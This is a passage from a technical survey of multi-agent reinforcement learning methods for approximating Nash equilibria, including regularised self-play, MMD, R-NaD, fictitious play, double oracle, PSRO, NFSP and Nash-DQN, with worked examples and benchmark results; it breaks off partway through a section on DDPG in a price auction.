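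The method also needs the derivatives of the dynamics and the cost functions, which a black-box simulator does not supply. With a simulator that can return to any state, one could estimate them by changing each state variable and action slightly and measuring how the next state and costs change. The computation grows quickly with the number of variables, since a 24-dimensional state alone has 300 second derivatives per player at every point on the path. Li and colleagues leave learning the dynamics during training to future work.

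Li and colleagues suggest reducing $\rho$ during training so that the players can improve on an imperfect guide. If the original equilibrium repels the learners, though, the cycle will return once $\rho$ falls below the stabilising value. In that case it is better to stop reducing $\rho$ just before that point and accept the remaining bias.

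## Regularised self-play in two-player zero-sum games

Regularisation penalises each player for moving away from a reference policy. In matching pennies, the game still moves the players' policies around the equilibrium, but the penalty also pulls them inwards, so they spiral in instead of circling.

### How the penalty stops the cycle

In matching pennies, with payoff $xy$, let the reference policy be a fair coin for both players, $x = y = 0$, and let each player pay $\tau/2$ times its squared distance from the reference. One simultaneous update is then

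$$x' = x + \eta(y - \tau x), \qquad y' = y - \eta(x + \tau y)$$

and it multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by

$$\sqrt{(1-\eta\tau)^2 + \eta^2}$$

Without a penalty, this factor is always above 1. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$ it is 0.955, so 100 updates shrink the distance to about 1% of its starting value. With the penalty, the run that started at $x = 0.5$ ends 0.005 from the equilibrium instead of 0.82.

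The guiding policies of Li and colleagues use the same idea, but their weight had to exceed a threshold. Here the eigenvalues are $\tau \pm i$, so any positive penalty works if the steps are small enough. For small $\tau$, the step size must stay below about $2\tau$.

### What the penalty costs

The penalty did no harm in matching pennies because the reference was already the equilibrium. Suppose instead that player 1's payoff is $xy + x = x(y+1)$ and both players choose numbers between −2 and 2. Player 1 can get a positive payoff unless player 2 chooses −1, and player 2 can get a positive payoff unless player 1 chooses 0, so the equilibrium is $(0, -1)$.

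With the same penalty as before, the gradients vanish where $y + 1 = 0.5x$ and $x = -0.5y$, which gives $(0.4, -0.8)$. Training settles there as smoothly as it did in matching pennies, so the learning curves look normal. But in the original game player 1 could gain 0.32 by switching to 2, and player 2 could gain 0.48 by switching to −2, so exploitability is 0.4.

A smaller penalty brings the result closer to the equilibrium but makes training much slower. The table uses the best fixed step size for each penalty weight.

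| Penalty weight $\tau$ | Distance of the result from the equilibrium | Updates to get 100 times closer to the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 930 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 92,000 |

Dividing the penalty by ten divides the bias by ten but multiplies the training time by a hundred. It therefore makes sense to start with a large penalty, which moves the players quickly towards the equilibrium, and shrink it during training.

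The alternative is to keep the penalty large and move the reference. Each round trains the players for 100 updates with $\tau = 0.5$, then makes the resulting policies the new reference. The first round ends near $(0.4, -0.8)$ and the second near $(0.16, -1.12)$. Each round cuts the distance from the true equilibrium to 45% of what it was. After six rounds, the players are within 0.01 of it, having used 600 updates rather than the 92,000 used with a small fixed penalty. The penalty stops distorting the result as the reference approaches the equilibrium.

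When policies are probabilities over actions, the usual penalty is the KL divergence from the reference. If the reference is uniformly random, this is the same as an entropy bonus, and at the regularised equilibrium each player chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{q(a)/\tau}$, where $q(a)$ is the action's expected payoff. Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium. Better actions are more likely, but every action has a positive probability.

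*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) shows the bias from regularisation in a version of rock-paper-scissors where every payoff doubles if at least one player chooses paper. The equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors 40%, 20% and 40% of the time. With $\tau = 0.5$ and a uniform reference, the regularised equilibrium is about 33%, 23% and 44%, and an opponent who always plays scissors wins 0.12 per game on average against it.

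There is a simple limit on how bad this can get. In a game with one decision and $A$ actions, each player's regularised policy maximises payoff plus $\tau$ times entropy. Entropy lies between 0 and $\ln A$, so no other policy can earn more than $\tau \ln A$ extra. In the example the limit is 0.55, well above the actual 0.12. In a dynamic game the same reasoning applies in every state, and the identity behind TRPO adds up the gains:

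$$d_k \le \frac{\tau \ln A}{1-\gamma}$$

With three actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the bound is also 0.55. It scales with $\tau$ and not with the rewards, so a penalty that is harmless when rewards are around 10 can outweigh rewards of around 0.1.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm around this penalty and called it magnetic mirror descent, or MMD. The reference policy is the "magnet". In each state, a player whose current policy is $\pi_t$ moves to

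$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \sum_a \pi(a)\, q_t(a) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

The sum is the expected payoff, and maximising it alone would make the player switch straight to a best response. The term with $\tau$ pulls the policy towards the reference, which stops the cycling. The term with $1/\eta$ keeps the new policy close to the current one, so $\eta$ acts as a step size.

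For a finite set of actions the solution is explicit:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \left[\pi_t(a)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{\tau\eta}\; e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\tau\eta)}$$

Suppose player 1 in matching pennies plays heads 75% of the time and player 2 plays heads 60% of the time. Heads is worth 0.2 to player 1 and tails −0.2. With $\eta = 0.1$ and no penalty, player 1 raises heads to 75.7%. Adding a penalty with $\tau = 0.5$ and a fair coin as the reference makes player 1 lower heads to 74.7% instead, because the penalty for deviating from the fair coin outweighs the advantage of heads.

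Sokota and colleagues proved that if both players use this update simultaneously in a zero-sum matrix game, with $\eta \le \tau/L^2$, they converge to the regularised equilibrium exponentially fast. Here $L$ is the largest payoff in absolute value, and each update multiplies the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most $1/(1+\eta\tau)$. A smaller $\tau$ therefore requires a smaller $\eta$ and slows convergence, as in the table above. The theorem extends to games with several moves if the players store their policies as probabilities of whole sequences of actions. It doesn't cover the version that people train with neural networks, which applies the update separately in each state and estimates $q_t$ from samples. It also doesn't cover a shrinking penalty or a moving reference, which Sokota and colleagues left to future work. In September 2026, Holeček and Lisý still credited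 MMD with a guarantee only for the regularised equilibrium.

Compared with TRPO and PPO, most of the formula is familiar.

| Method | What limits the size of an update | What pulls the policy towards a reference |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | A fixed limit on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi)$ | Nothing |
| PPO | Clipping of the probability ratio | An optional entropy bonus, usually small |
| MMD | A penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$ | A penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ |

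MMD takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction from TRPO, which penalises the new policy more heavily for starting to use an action that the old policy rarely chose. According to Sokota and colleagues, earlier work found that the direction made little difference on simulated robot tasks.

The entropy weight matters much more. A common value for PPO on Atari games is 0.01. For their two-player games, where a win is worth 1, Sokota and colleagues used a weight that fell to 0.16 after a million simulator steps and 0.05 after ten million. They implemented deep MMD by taking a standard PPO program, reversing the direction of the KL penalty and changing settings such as the entropy weight.

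### Tests against regret minimisation and PPO

The standard method for small games with hidden information is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). For each information state, which contains everything a player has seen and done so far, CFR records each action's regret, or how much more the action would have earned than the current strategy did. It weights these regrets by how likely the opponent and chance were to lead to that state, then favours the actions with the highest accumulated regret. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the strategies used converges to a Nash equilibrium, though the latest strategy may not.

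CFR is harder to combine with neural networks. The most direct sampled version has to correct each result for the probability of sampling the whole play, which makes the learning signal very noisy in long games. CFR also requires extracting the average strategy from many networks.

Sokota and colleagues compared tabular MMD with CFR on four small games, the largest with 9,300 decision and chance points. With a shrinking penalty or a moving reference, the latest MMD policies kept approaching equilibrium at about the same speed as CFR or faster. CFR+, an improved version of CFR, performed best. A moving reference sometimes worked much faster than a shrinking penalty, as in the $xy + x$ example.

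Sokota and colleagues then trained neural networks on two larger games and measured how well a newly trained opponent could do against each result. After ten million steps, this opponent's average score per game was 0.20 and 0.15 against MMD, 0.74 and 0.78 against a player who moved at random, and 1.00 and 0.90 against PPO, where 1 means winning every game. PPO did worse than random play, so it seemed a very bad choice for such games. However, they had tuned MMD's penalty and step size but run PPO with its default settings.

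### R-NaD and the Stratego programs

Researchers at DeepMind had meanwhile applied regularisation to a much larger problem, the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent can see where each piece is but not its type until it fights. The two players' pieces can be arranged in about $10^{66}$ ways at the start. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained a program called DeepNash with an algorithm called regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), which repeats three steps.

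1. It changes the rewards so that a player pays for actions that it takes more often than its reference policy does, and its opponent receives the payment. Player 1's new reward is

$$r_1 - \tau \log\frac{\pi_1(a_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref},1}(a_1)} + \tau \log\frac{\pi_2(a_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref},2}(a_2)}$$

2. It trains both players on the changed game until they settle. Each action's probability rises or falls in proportion to how much better or worse it is than the average action.
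3. It makes the resulting policies the new reference and starts again.

Each player's penalty is added to the other's reward, so the modified game is still zero-sum. The policies in step 2 approach a unique fixed point, and the sequence of fixed points provably converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, using $\tau = 0.2$ and starting from a reference policy that plays heads 99.9% of the time. They give the result of the first round, and solving the same equations again gives the results of the next two.

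| Round | Player 1 plays heads | Player 2 plays heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90% | 26% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 47% | 39% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 48% | 50% | 0.02 |

Step 2 cannot run to the end in Stratego, so DeepNash kept each reference for a fixed number of learning steps, from 10,000 to 100,000, and moved gradually from one to the next. Training took 7.21 million learning steps with 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games. A standard neural network policy gives every action some probability, so DeepNash occasionally made terrible moves that a patient opponent could wait for. Perolat and colleagues therefore continued training with a rule that removed actions with a probability below 3%.

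In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong players on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, and ranked third there. The result showed that regularised self-play scales to very large games. However, the convergence proof covers the exact version of the three steps, not a neural network trained for a limited time, and nobody can calculate exploitability in a game of this size.

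Ataraxos is now the strongest Stratego program. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report that it cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier efforts had cost millions and still fallen short of the best humans. Ataraxos combines self-play training with search during the game, examining possible continuations before each move, while DeepNash did not use search.

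Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, in a 20-game series with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. According to the Ataraxos project page, the program played a fixed strategy and Niemeijer knew this, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it in later games. This makes the result better evidence of a low deviation gain than a series against opponents who expect the program to adapt. But 20 games against one human are a weaker test than training an opponent for millions of games solely to beat the program.

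### The 2025 benchmark

MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* recounts that researchers had long assumed that algorithms built on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose policy gradient methods in games with hidden information. PPO's failure in the 2022 test fitted that assumption, but Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had run with the wrong settings. PPO's objective has the same ingredients as MMD's, and few people had tried the strong entropy bonuses that MMD used.

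Testing this required games large enough to need neural networks but small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. Small poker games were unsuitable because success in them means learning near-exact probabilities for a few recurring situations, whereas a large game requires good play in situations the learner has never seen. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that calculate exploitability exactly for five larger games, usually in 30 to 90 seconds.

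| Game | Information states | Player 1's average payoff at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 |

In Liar's Dice, each player rolls two five-sided dice in secret, and the players take turns making rising claims about all four dice until one challenges the other. In the other games, the players place pieces on a board of nine cells without seeing each other's moves. Phantom tic-tac-toe is ordinary tic-tac-toe with this restriction, and in Dark Hex each player tries to connect two opposite edges. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again, except in the "abrupt" versions, where the player loses the turn.

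Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms:

- PPO, MMD and PPG (phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO that trains the policy and the critic in separate phases) represented general-purpose policy gradient methods.
- NFSP came from fictitious play and PSRO from double oracle, two methods that repeatedly train best responses.
- ESCHER came from CFR. It avoids the noisy corrections by learning a value function, but has to collect its data with uniformly random play.
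- R-NaD was the algorithm behind DeepNash.

All of them used the same network size, and the three general-purpose methods started from the strong entropy bonus of the 2022 MMD experiments. For each pair of game and algorithm, Rudolph and colleagues drew 50 configurations by multiplying most of the default settings by random powers of two, and trained each one with three random seeds for ten million simulator steps. They then reran the best five configurations with ten new seeds, so that lucky seeds during tuning could not inflate the final results. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs took more than 345,000 processor hours in total, or about 49 hours per run.

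PPO, PPG and MMD had the lowest exploitability and were roughly equal. No method based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR beat them. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was far behind in every game. PSRO did poorly in most games. It sometimes found an exact equilibrium in Dark Hex, but player 1 can always win that game, so one winning plan is enough. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

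So PPO's bad result in 2022 came largely from its settings. It is less clear how far the ranking of the other methods generalises. Rudolph and colleagues stress that they have not established their hypothesis as true, and give several reasons for caution:

- There were only five games, and four of them are variants of games on the same nine-cell board.
- Fictitious play and double oracle each had one representative, in its original version, although dozens of variants exist.
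- They chose the defaults, the tuning method and the limit of ten million steps. In early tests, every algorithm went on improving after that.

The step limit may matter most for R-NaD, because it has to let the players settle, move the reference policy, and repeat this many times. DeepNash trained on billions of games, while each run here had ten million steps. The result therefore shows that R-NaD is a poor choice for short training runs, but it is weaker evidence about long ones.

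### What later work adds

Two results from 2026 are relevant to the benchmark's conclusions, though neither repeats its comparison. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trained a network to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using plain policy gradient self-play and a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder.

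Averaging helped there too, as a running average of the network's parameters over training always played better than the latest parameters. This takes less memory than averaging strategies because it needs only one extra copy of the network, but the theorem that average strategies approach an equilibrium does not apply to averaged parameters. The match results show that simple self-play can produce very strong play, though the opponents won 26% and 36% of the games, and they do not measure how much an opponent dedicated to beating it could win.

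Holeček and Lisý accept that well-tuned policy gradient methods reach excellent policies when games are easy to simulate, but they focus on games where real steps are hard to collect. Their system learns a model of the game from both players' actions, then trains the players largely on games imagined by the model. In five benchmark games, it used real data much more efficiently than the same kind of learner without a model, especially early in training. They chose R-NaD to train the players inside the model, partly because it reportedly needs less tuning for each game and partly because they wanted its proof of convergence to carry over. They rejected REINFORCE with an entropy bonus, the usual learner in such systems, as too sensitive to its settings.

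That sensitivity is the main difficulty in applying the benchmark's result to a new game. Rudolph and colleagues selected settings by exact exploitability, which they calculated from each game's complete rules. Someone with only a black-box simulator cannot do this and would have to choose between 50 configurations using estimates. A reasonable plan is to start with PPO or MMD and an entropy weight of 0.05 to 0.2 if a win is worth 1, scaling the weight in proportion for other reward sizes and shrinking it during training. The main settings to vary are the entropy weight and how fast it shrinks, because these differ between the PPO that lost almost every game in 2022 and the PPO that matched MMD three years later.

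## Training best responses in turn

In the methods so far, the players mostly learn at the same time. The alternative is to freeze every player but one and train that player until it has an approximate best response. Freezing the others restores the fixed environment that single-player learning algorithms assume. An outer loop selects which opponents to freeze next.

### Responding to the latest policies

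The simplest training loop is iterated best response, in which each player in turn trains against the others' latest policies. It stores one policy per player and returns the final set. If no policy changes during a full round, the players have reached an equilibrium.

In the fish war, a country's best response is 0.55 times the fraction of the stock that the others leave. If two countries start from the cooperative share of 0.275 and both respond at the same time in each round, their shares go to 0.399, 0.331, 0.368 and 0.348 before settling at the equilibrium of 0.355. Each round multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by −0.55, because a country cuts its own share by 0.0055 when the other's share rises by 0.01.

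With three countries, the equilibrium share is $0.55/2.1 = 0.262$. Each country now responds to two others, so each round multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by −1.1, and the shares move further away from it.

| Round | All three respond at once | Countries 1, 2 and 3 respond in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.275 each | 0.275, 0.275, 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.248 each | 0.248, 0.263, 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.278 each | 0.257, 0.260, 0.265 |
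| 3 | 0.244 each | 0.261, 0.261, 0.263 |
| 4 | 0.281 each | 0.262, 0.261, 0.262 |

If all three countries keep responding at once, by round 18 they try to take more fish in total than the stock contains. Responding in turn works because the fish war has a potential, which rises with each best response by a single country but can fall when several respond at once. In any potential game with finitely many deterministic policies, improving one player at a time must end at an equilibrium, because each change raises the potential and so no combination of policies can recur. Smaller moves also help, because the factor becomes −0.05 if all three countries go only halfway to their best responses.

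If a game has no potential function, training best responses in turn may not bring the players closer to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the players cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and exploitability never improves. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that this procedure cannot converge in a game without a deterministic equilibrium, because its policies are always deterministic.

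### Responding to the average

In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to the average of the others' past policies, and the loop returns the averages. In the three-country fish war, if all countries respond at once to the others' average past share, that average goes from 0.275 to 0.261 and then to 0.262.

Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Convergence is slow in rock-paper-scissors. If both players start with rock, each plays rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes this pattern. The exploitability of the averages is 0.22 after 9 rounds and 0.022 after 900, so a tenfold improvement takes 100 times as many rounds.

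Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks at this rate, in proportion to $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds, in all such games. Wang disproved this with a game of ten actions per player in which the error shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono then proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) that for every whole number $k \geq 2$ there is a game with a rate of $t^{-1/k}$. Their game for $k = 4$ has 20 actions per player, and reducing its error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. These games were built to be slow, and experiments had long suggested Karlin's rate.

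Fictitious play converges in potential games as well as in two-player zero-sum games, though *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that its worst-case rate in potential games is exponentially slow. In other games it can cycle forever.

Averaging two policies in a dynamic game means weighting their action probabilities in each state by how likely each policy's own actions are to lead there. Suppose one of a poker player's past policies always folds at the first bet, and the other always calls and then raises 80% of the time in the second round. Only the second policy reaches the second round, so the average policy must raise 80% of the time there, whatever the first would have done. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) uses this weighting to run fictitious play directly on games with many moves, with computation proportional to the size of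 the game instead of exponential in it.

### Responding to an equilibrium over a population

Fictitious play gives its early, poor policies the same weight as later ones. Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a small game.

1. Each player starts with a population of one policy.
2. The loop plays every combination of stored policies against one another and records the average returns in a payoff table.
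3. It finds a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in which each player picks one of its stored policies. For two-player zero-sum games, linear programming does this quickly.
4. Each player trains a best response to the others' equilibrium mixture and adds it to its population.
5. The loop stops when no new policy earns more than the mixture does, and returns the mixture.

If both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock, the best response is paper, so both populations become rock and paper. The equilibrium of that smaller game is for both to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once the populations contain all three actions, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No action does better against that mixture, so double oracle stops at the exact equilibrium of the full game. Double oracle always stops in a finite two-player game, because every round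 before the last adds a missing policy and there are only finitely many.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use deep reinforcement learning for step 4 and allow any number of players and any rule for choosing the mixture in step 3. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced PSRO and showed that the other loops are special cases of it. PSRO becomes iterated best response when all the weight is on the latest stored policy, fictitious play when the weights are equal, and simultaneous learning when all the weight is on the policies still in training.

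| Loop | Each player trains against | It stores | It returns | It converges, with exact responses, in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | The others' latest policies | One policy per player | The latest policies | Finite potential games, if players update in turn |
| Fictitious play | The average of the others' past policies | All past policies, or their average | The average | Finite two-player zero-sum games and potential games |
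| Double oracle | The others' equilibrium mixture | Populations and a payoff table | The equilibrium mixture | Finite two-player games |
| PSRO | Any mixture of the others' stored policies | Populations and a payoff table | A mixture | Depends on the mixture rule |

An opponent that plays a mixture draws one policy at the start of each game and keeps it, so the learner faces a fixed but partly hidden environment. In the fish war, suppose country 2 draws either 0.275 or 0.399 with equal probability and takes that fraction of the stock every year. After one year, country 1 can tell which it is from the remaining stock. Country 1 should then take 0.399 if country 2 takes 0.275, and 0.331 if country 2 takes 0.399. A network whose only input is the current stock cannot do this reliably, so the learner needs memory, such as a recurrent network or a record of past observations.

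The payoff table also grows quickly with the number of players. With 20 policies each, two players have 400 combinations to simulate and five players have 3.2 million. Lanctot and colleagues offer a parallel version that replaces the table with running estimates, but its players respond to slightly outdated policies. In games that are not zero-sum, step 3 also becomes hard. The small game may have several equilibria, and *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) notes that finding even one is PPAD-hard, which means that no known efficient method always works.

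### Why a fast learner does not make the equilibrium fast to find

Even if a learner returned an exact best response instantly, finding the equilibrium could take an enormous number of rounds. Zhang and Sandholm prove this for double oracle with a game in which two players each choose a number by picking $k$ binary digits, one per move, without seeing the other's digits. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is exactly one higher. In the only equilibrium, both players choose the highest number.

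If the highest stored number is $m$ and both players have it, the equilibrium of the stored game is for both to play $m$. The unique best response is $m+1$, which wins 2, while any larger number wins only 1. The highest stored number therefore rises by at most one per round of double oracle. With 20 binary digits there are about a million numbers, and double oracle needs about 350,000 rounds on average from a random start. Until the highest possible number enters the population, each player could still gain 2 points by deviating, so the approximation doesn't improve. Yet the number of states grows only in proportion to $k$.

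A less exact learner would finish sooner, because it might return a larger number that also wins. Zhang and Sandholm point out that in practice double oracle often needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games. Their result rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence, but it does not predict how many rounds a typical game needs.

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, prove a limit that applies to every method of this kind. In a zero-sum game where each player has $N$ policies, finding an approximate equilibrium takes about $\sqrt{N}$ units of time in general, even if a perfect learner finds the best response to any mixture in one unit and evaluating the payoff of any pair of policies also takes one unit. Without the best responses, it takes about $N$ units.

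In a dynamic game, $N$ is very large. With 20 states and three actions in each, a player has $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, deterministic policies, and $\sqrt{N}$ is 59,049. With 100 states, $\sqrt{N}$ is about $7 \times 10^{23}$. A best response identifies one policy that beats the current mixture but gives little information about which mixture no policy can beat, and there is no shortcut for an arbitrary payoff table. Dynamic games have structure that an arbitrary table lacks, and the methods at the end of this section use it.

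### When the responses are not exact

In practice, training a best response takes time and gives only an approximation. If each response takes a million simulator steps at a millisecond each, 100 rounds for two players take 200 million steps, or about 2.3 days on one processor. Starting each run from an earlier policy saves time, but the learner may then stay close to that policy and miss a very different response that earns more.

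Double oracle can stop too early if the learner misses a response. In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the learner fails to discover scissors after the second round and returns paper again. The new policy gains nothing, so the loop stops and returns paper as the equilibrium. Paper has the maximum exploitability of 1, but the output looks the same as it would after a successful run.

More generally, if each learned response is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one and the loop stops when the learned response gains at most $\delta$, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon + \delta$ by changing strategy. But deep reinforcement learning comes with no known $\varepsilon$, so *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) calls its result an empirical equilibrium. The paper identifies one exception. In its game, the defending side tries to minimize the number of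 captured flags, which cannot fall below zero, so a learned defence that allows no captures must be a best response.

Iterated best response is less sensitive to learning errors in the fish war. If the learner always stops 0.02 short of the best response, two countries settle at 0.342 instead of 0.355, and each could gain only 0.03 by deviating. Fictitious play can also tolerate some error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) added random errors to fictitious play's best responses in a small poker game. More noise gave worse results, but play kept improving at every noise level tested.

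### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver also removed the need to finish training one response before starting the next. In neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), each player trains two networks continuously. One learns a best response by Q-learning, and the other imitates the player's past best responses, so it approximates the average policy.

The Q-learning network trains on a buffer of recent play, while the averaging network trains on a uniform sample of all the best-response actions the player has taken. When Heinrich and Silver replaced this sample with a window of recent actions, training diverged.

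During play, each player must choose whether to follow its best-response network or its average-policy network. If all players follow their average policies, they generate the data needed to learn best responses to those averages, as fictitious play requires, but none of the best-response actions that the averaging network has to imitate. Each player therefore follows its best response in 10% of games and its average policy in the rest. Progress stalled when players followed their best responses in 50% of games.

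NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 in Leduc poker, a game with six cards. Exact fictitious play on tables typically takes about 1,000 rounds to reach that level. Ordinary deep Q-learning in self-play remained highly exploitable, and so did its average policy, because its players always followed their latest responses and saw only a narrow, changing set of situations. In Limit Texas Hold'em, NFSP lost to the three best programs of a 2014 competition by 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, whereas folding every hand would lose 750 thousandths.

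Lanctot and colleagues compared NFSP with PSRO on a harder version of Leduc. PSRO improved faster at first, but NFSP ended with lower exploitability. They suggest this is because PSRO chooses one complete policy at the start of each game, while NFSP learns separate probabilities for each situation. PSRO did better than NFSP against weak opponents. In the 2025 benchmark of Rudolph and colleagues, neither method outperformed well-tuned PPO.

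### Descending exploitability

Best responses can also be used to compute the sum of the players' deviation gains, which then serves as a loss to reduce by gradient descent. In matching pennies, with $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, this sum is $|x| + |y|$, so gradient descent moves $x$ and $y$ towards the equilibrium at zero instead of circling it. However, each step requires computing new best responses.

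A tempting shortcut is to train one responding policy per player alongside the main policies. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, explain why this fails in the same game. When player 1's preference changes from heads to tails, the response that beat it becomes the worst possible one, and the responder has to learn again from the start. They propose two remedies:

- A best-response function is a network that takes the players' current strategies as input and outputs a response for each player. It can learn to answer heads with tails and tails with heads, so it adapts at once when a strategy changes.
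- A best-response ensemble keeps several candidate responses per player and uses whichever does best against the current strategies. All candidates keep training, with more weight on the better ones, because otherwise one candidate can win every comparison and the others never improve.

In both cases the responses train to increase the measured deviation gains, while the main strategies train to reduce them. Martin and Sandholm found that these methods beat earlier gradient methods on a range of games with continuous actions. With a black-box simulator, one can estimate the necessary gradients by randomly perturbing the strategies and comparing the returns.

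The learned responses can underestimate the true gains from deviating but not overestimate them, so if the responses are poor, the loss can reach zero while a better response still exists. The best-response function also becomes unwieldy when the strategies are networks, because it must take all their parameters as input. Even a small policy network with 10,000 parameters gives it a 10,000-dimensional input.

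### Solving a small game in each state

Double oracle and fictitious play treat a whole policy as one choice, so the number of policies matters a great deal. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the fact that a two-player zero-sum dynamic game splits into one small game per state. Its largest randomly generated test game has six states, six actions per player and six time steps. Each player has about $10^{28}$ deterministic policies, but there are only 36 combinations of state and time step, each with a six-by-six payoff matrix.

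Their algorithm, Nash-DQN, is a neural network version of the idea behind Littman's minimax-Q. A network estimates the value $Q(x, a_1, a_2)$ of every pair of actions in a state, which gives the payoff matrix. For each stored record $(x, a_1, a_2, r, x')$, the algorithm solves the matrix game at the next state $x'$ with a standard solver and trains the network towards

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{p} \min_{q} \; p^\top Q'(x', \cdot, \cdot)\, q$$

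where $p$ and $q$ are the players' action probabilities and $Q'$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. Old records stay valid, as they do for MADDPG's critic. With tables instead of networks and more careful exploration, the number of steps needed is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on six two-player video games, which they shortened to 300 steps, and trained each algorithm for 50,000 games. They then froze the result and trained a new deep Q-learning opponent to beat it. The table shows that opponent's best average score against the best of the trained models in five of the games. A score of 0 is a draw.

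| Game | Against NFSP | Against PSRO | Against Nash-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 27.63 | 85.20 | −74.57 |
| Pong | 3.59 | 5.02 | −1.72 |
| Double Dunk | 2.61 | 6.95 | −0.25 |
| Surround | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.03 |
| Slime Volley | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.20 |

Nash-DQN was the hardest to beat in most of the games. But the opponents' negative scores show that the test is weak. These games are symmetric, so an opponent that copied the frozen policy would draw on average. An opponent that loses by 75 points at Boxing is therefore far from a best response, and its score is little evidence of how exploitable the policy is.

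Nash-DQN has to solve a matrix game for every record in every update and for every move it plays, which Ding and colleagues name as its main computational burden. It also needs a finite list of actions. An earlier algorithm of the same name, from *Deep Q-Learning for Nash Equilibria* (Casgrain, Ning and Jaimungal, 2019), handles continuous actions and players whose interests are only partly opposed. Its network outputs the coefficients of a quadratic approximation to each player's value as a function of everyone's actions. The equilibrium in each state then has an explicit formula, so the algorithm doesn't need a solver. However, the true values must be close to quadratic near the equilibrium. Because the policies are deterministic, the method also can't learn an equilibrium that requires randomising.

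## Settings, seeds and which equilibrium comes out

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same game can produce different policies. One run may have failed because of a bad learning rate or an unlucky random seed, the number that fixes the initial network weights and the noise. Or both may have succeeded and reached different equilibria. Learning curves rarely show which happened, so the clearest evidence comes from games whose equilibria one can work out by hand.

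### DDPG in a price auction

Graf, Zobernig and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria*, used such a game to test how much DDPG depends on its settings. Two identical firms sell the same product, which costs them 20 per unit. In each round, each firm bids a price of up to 100, and an auction fills a fixed demand, starting with the lower bid. Every unit sells at the highest accepted bid.

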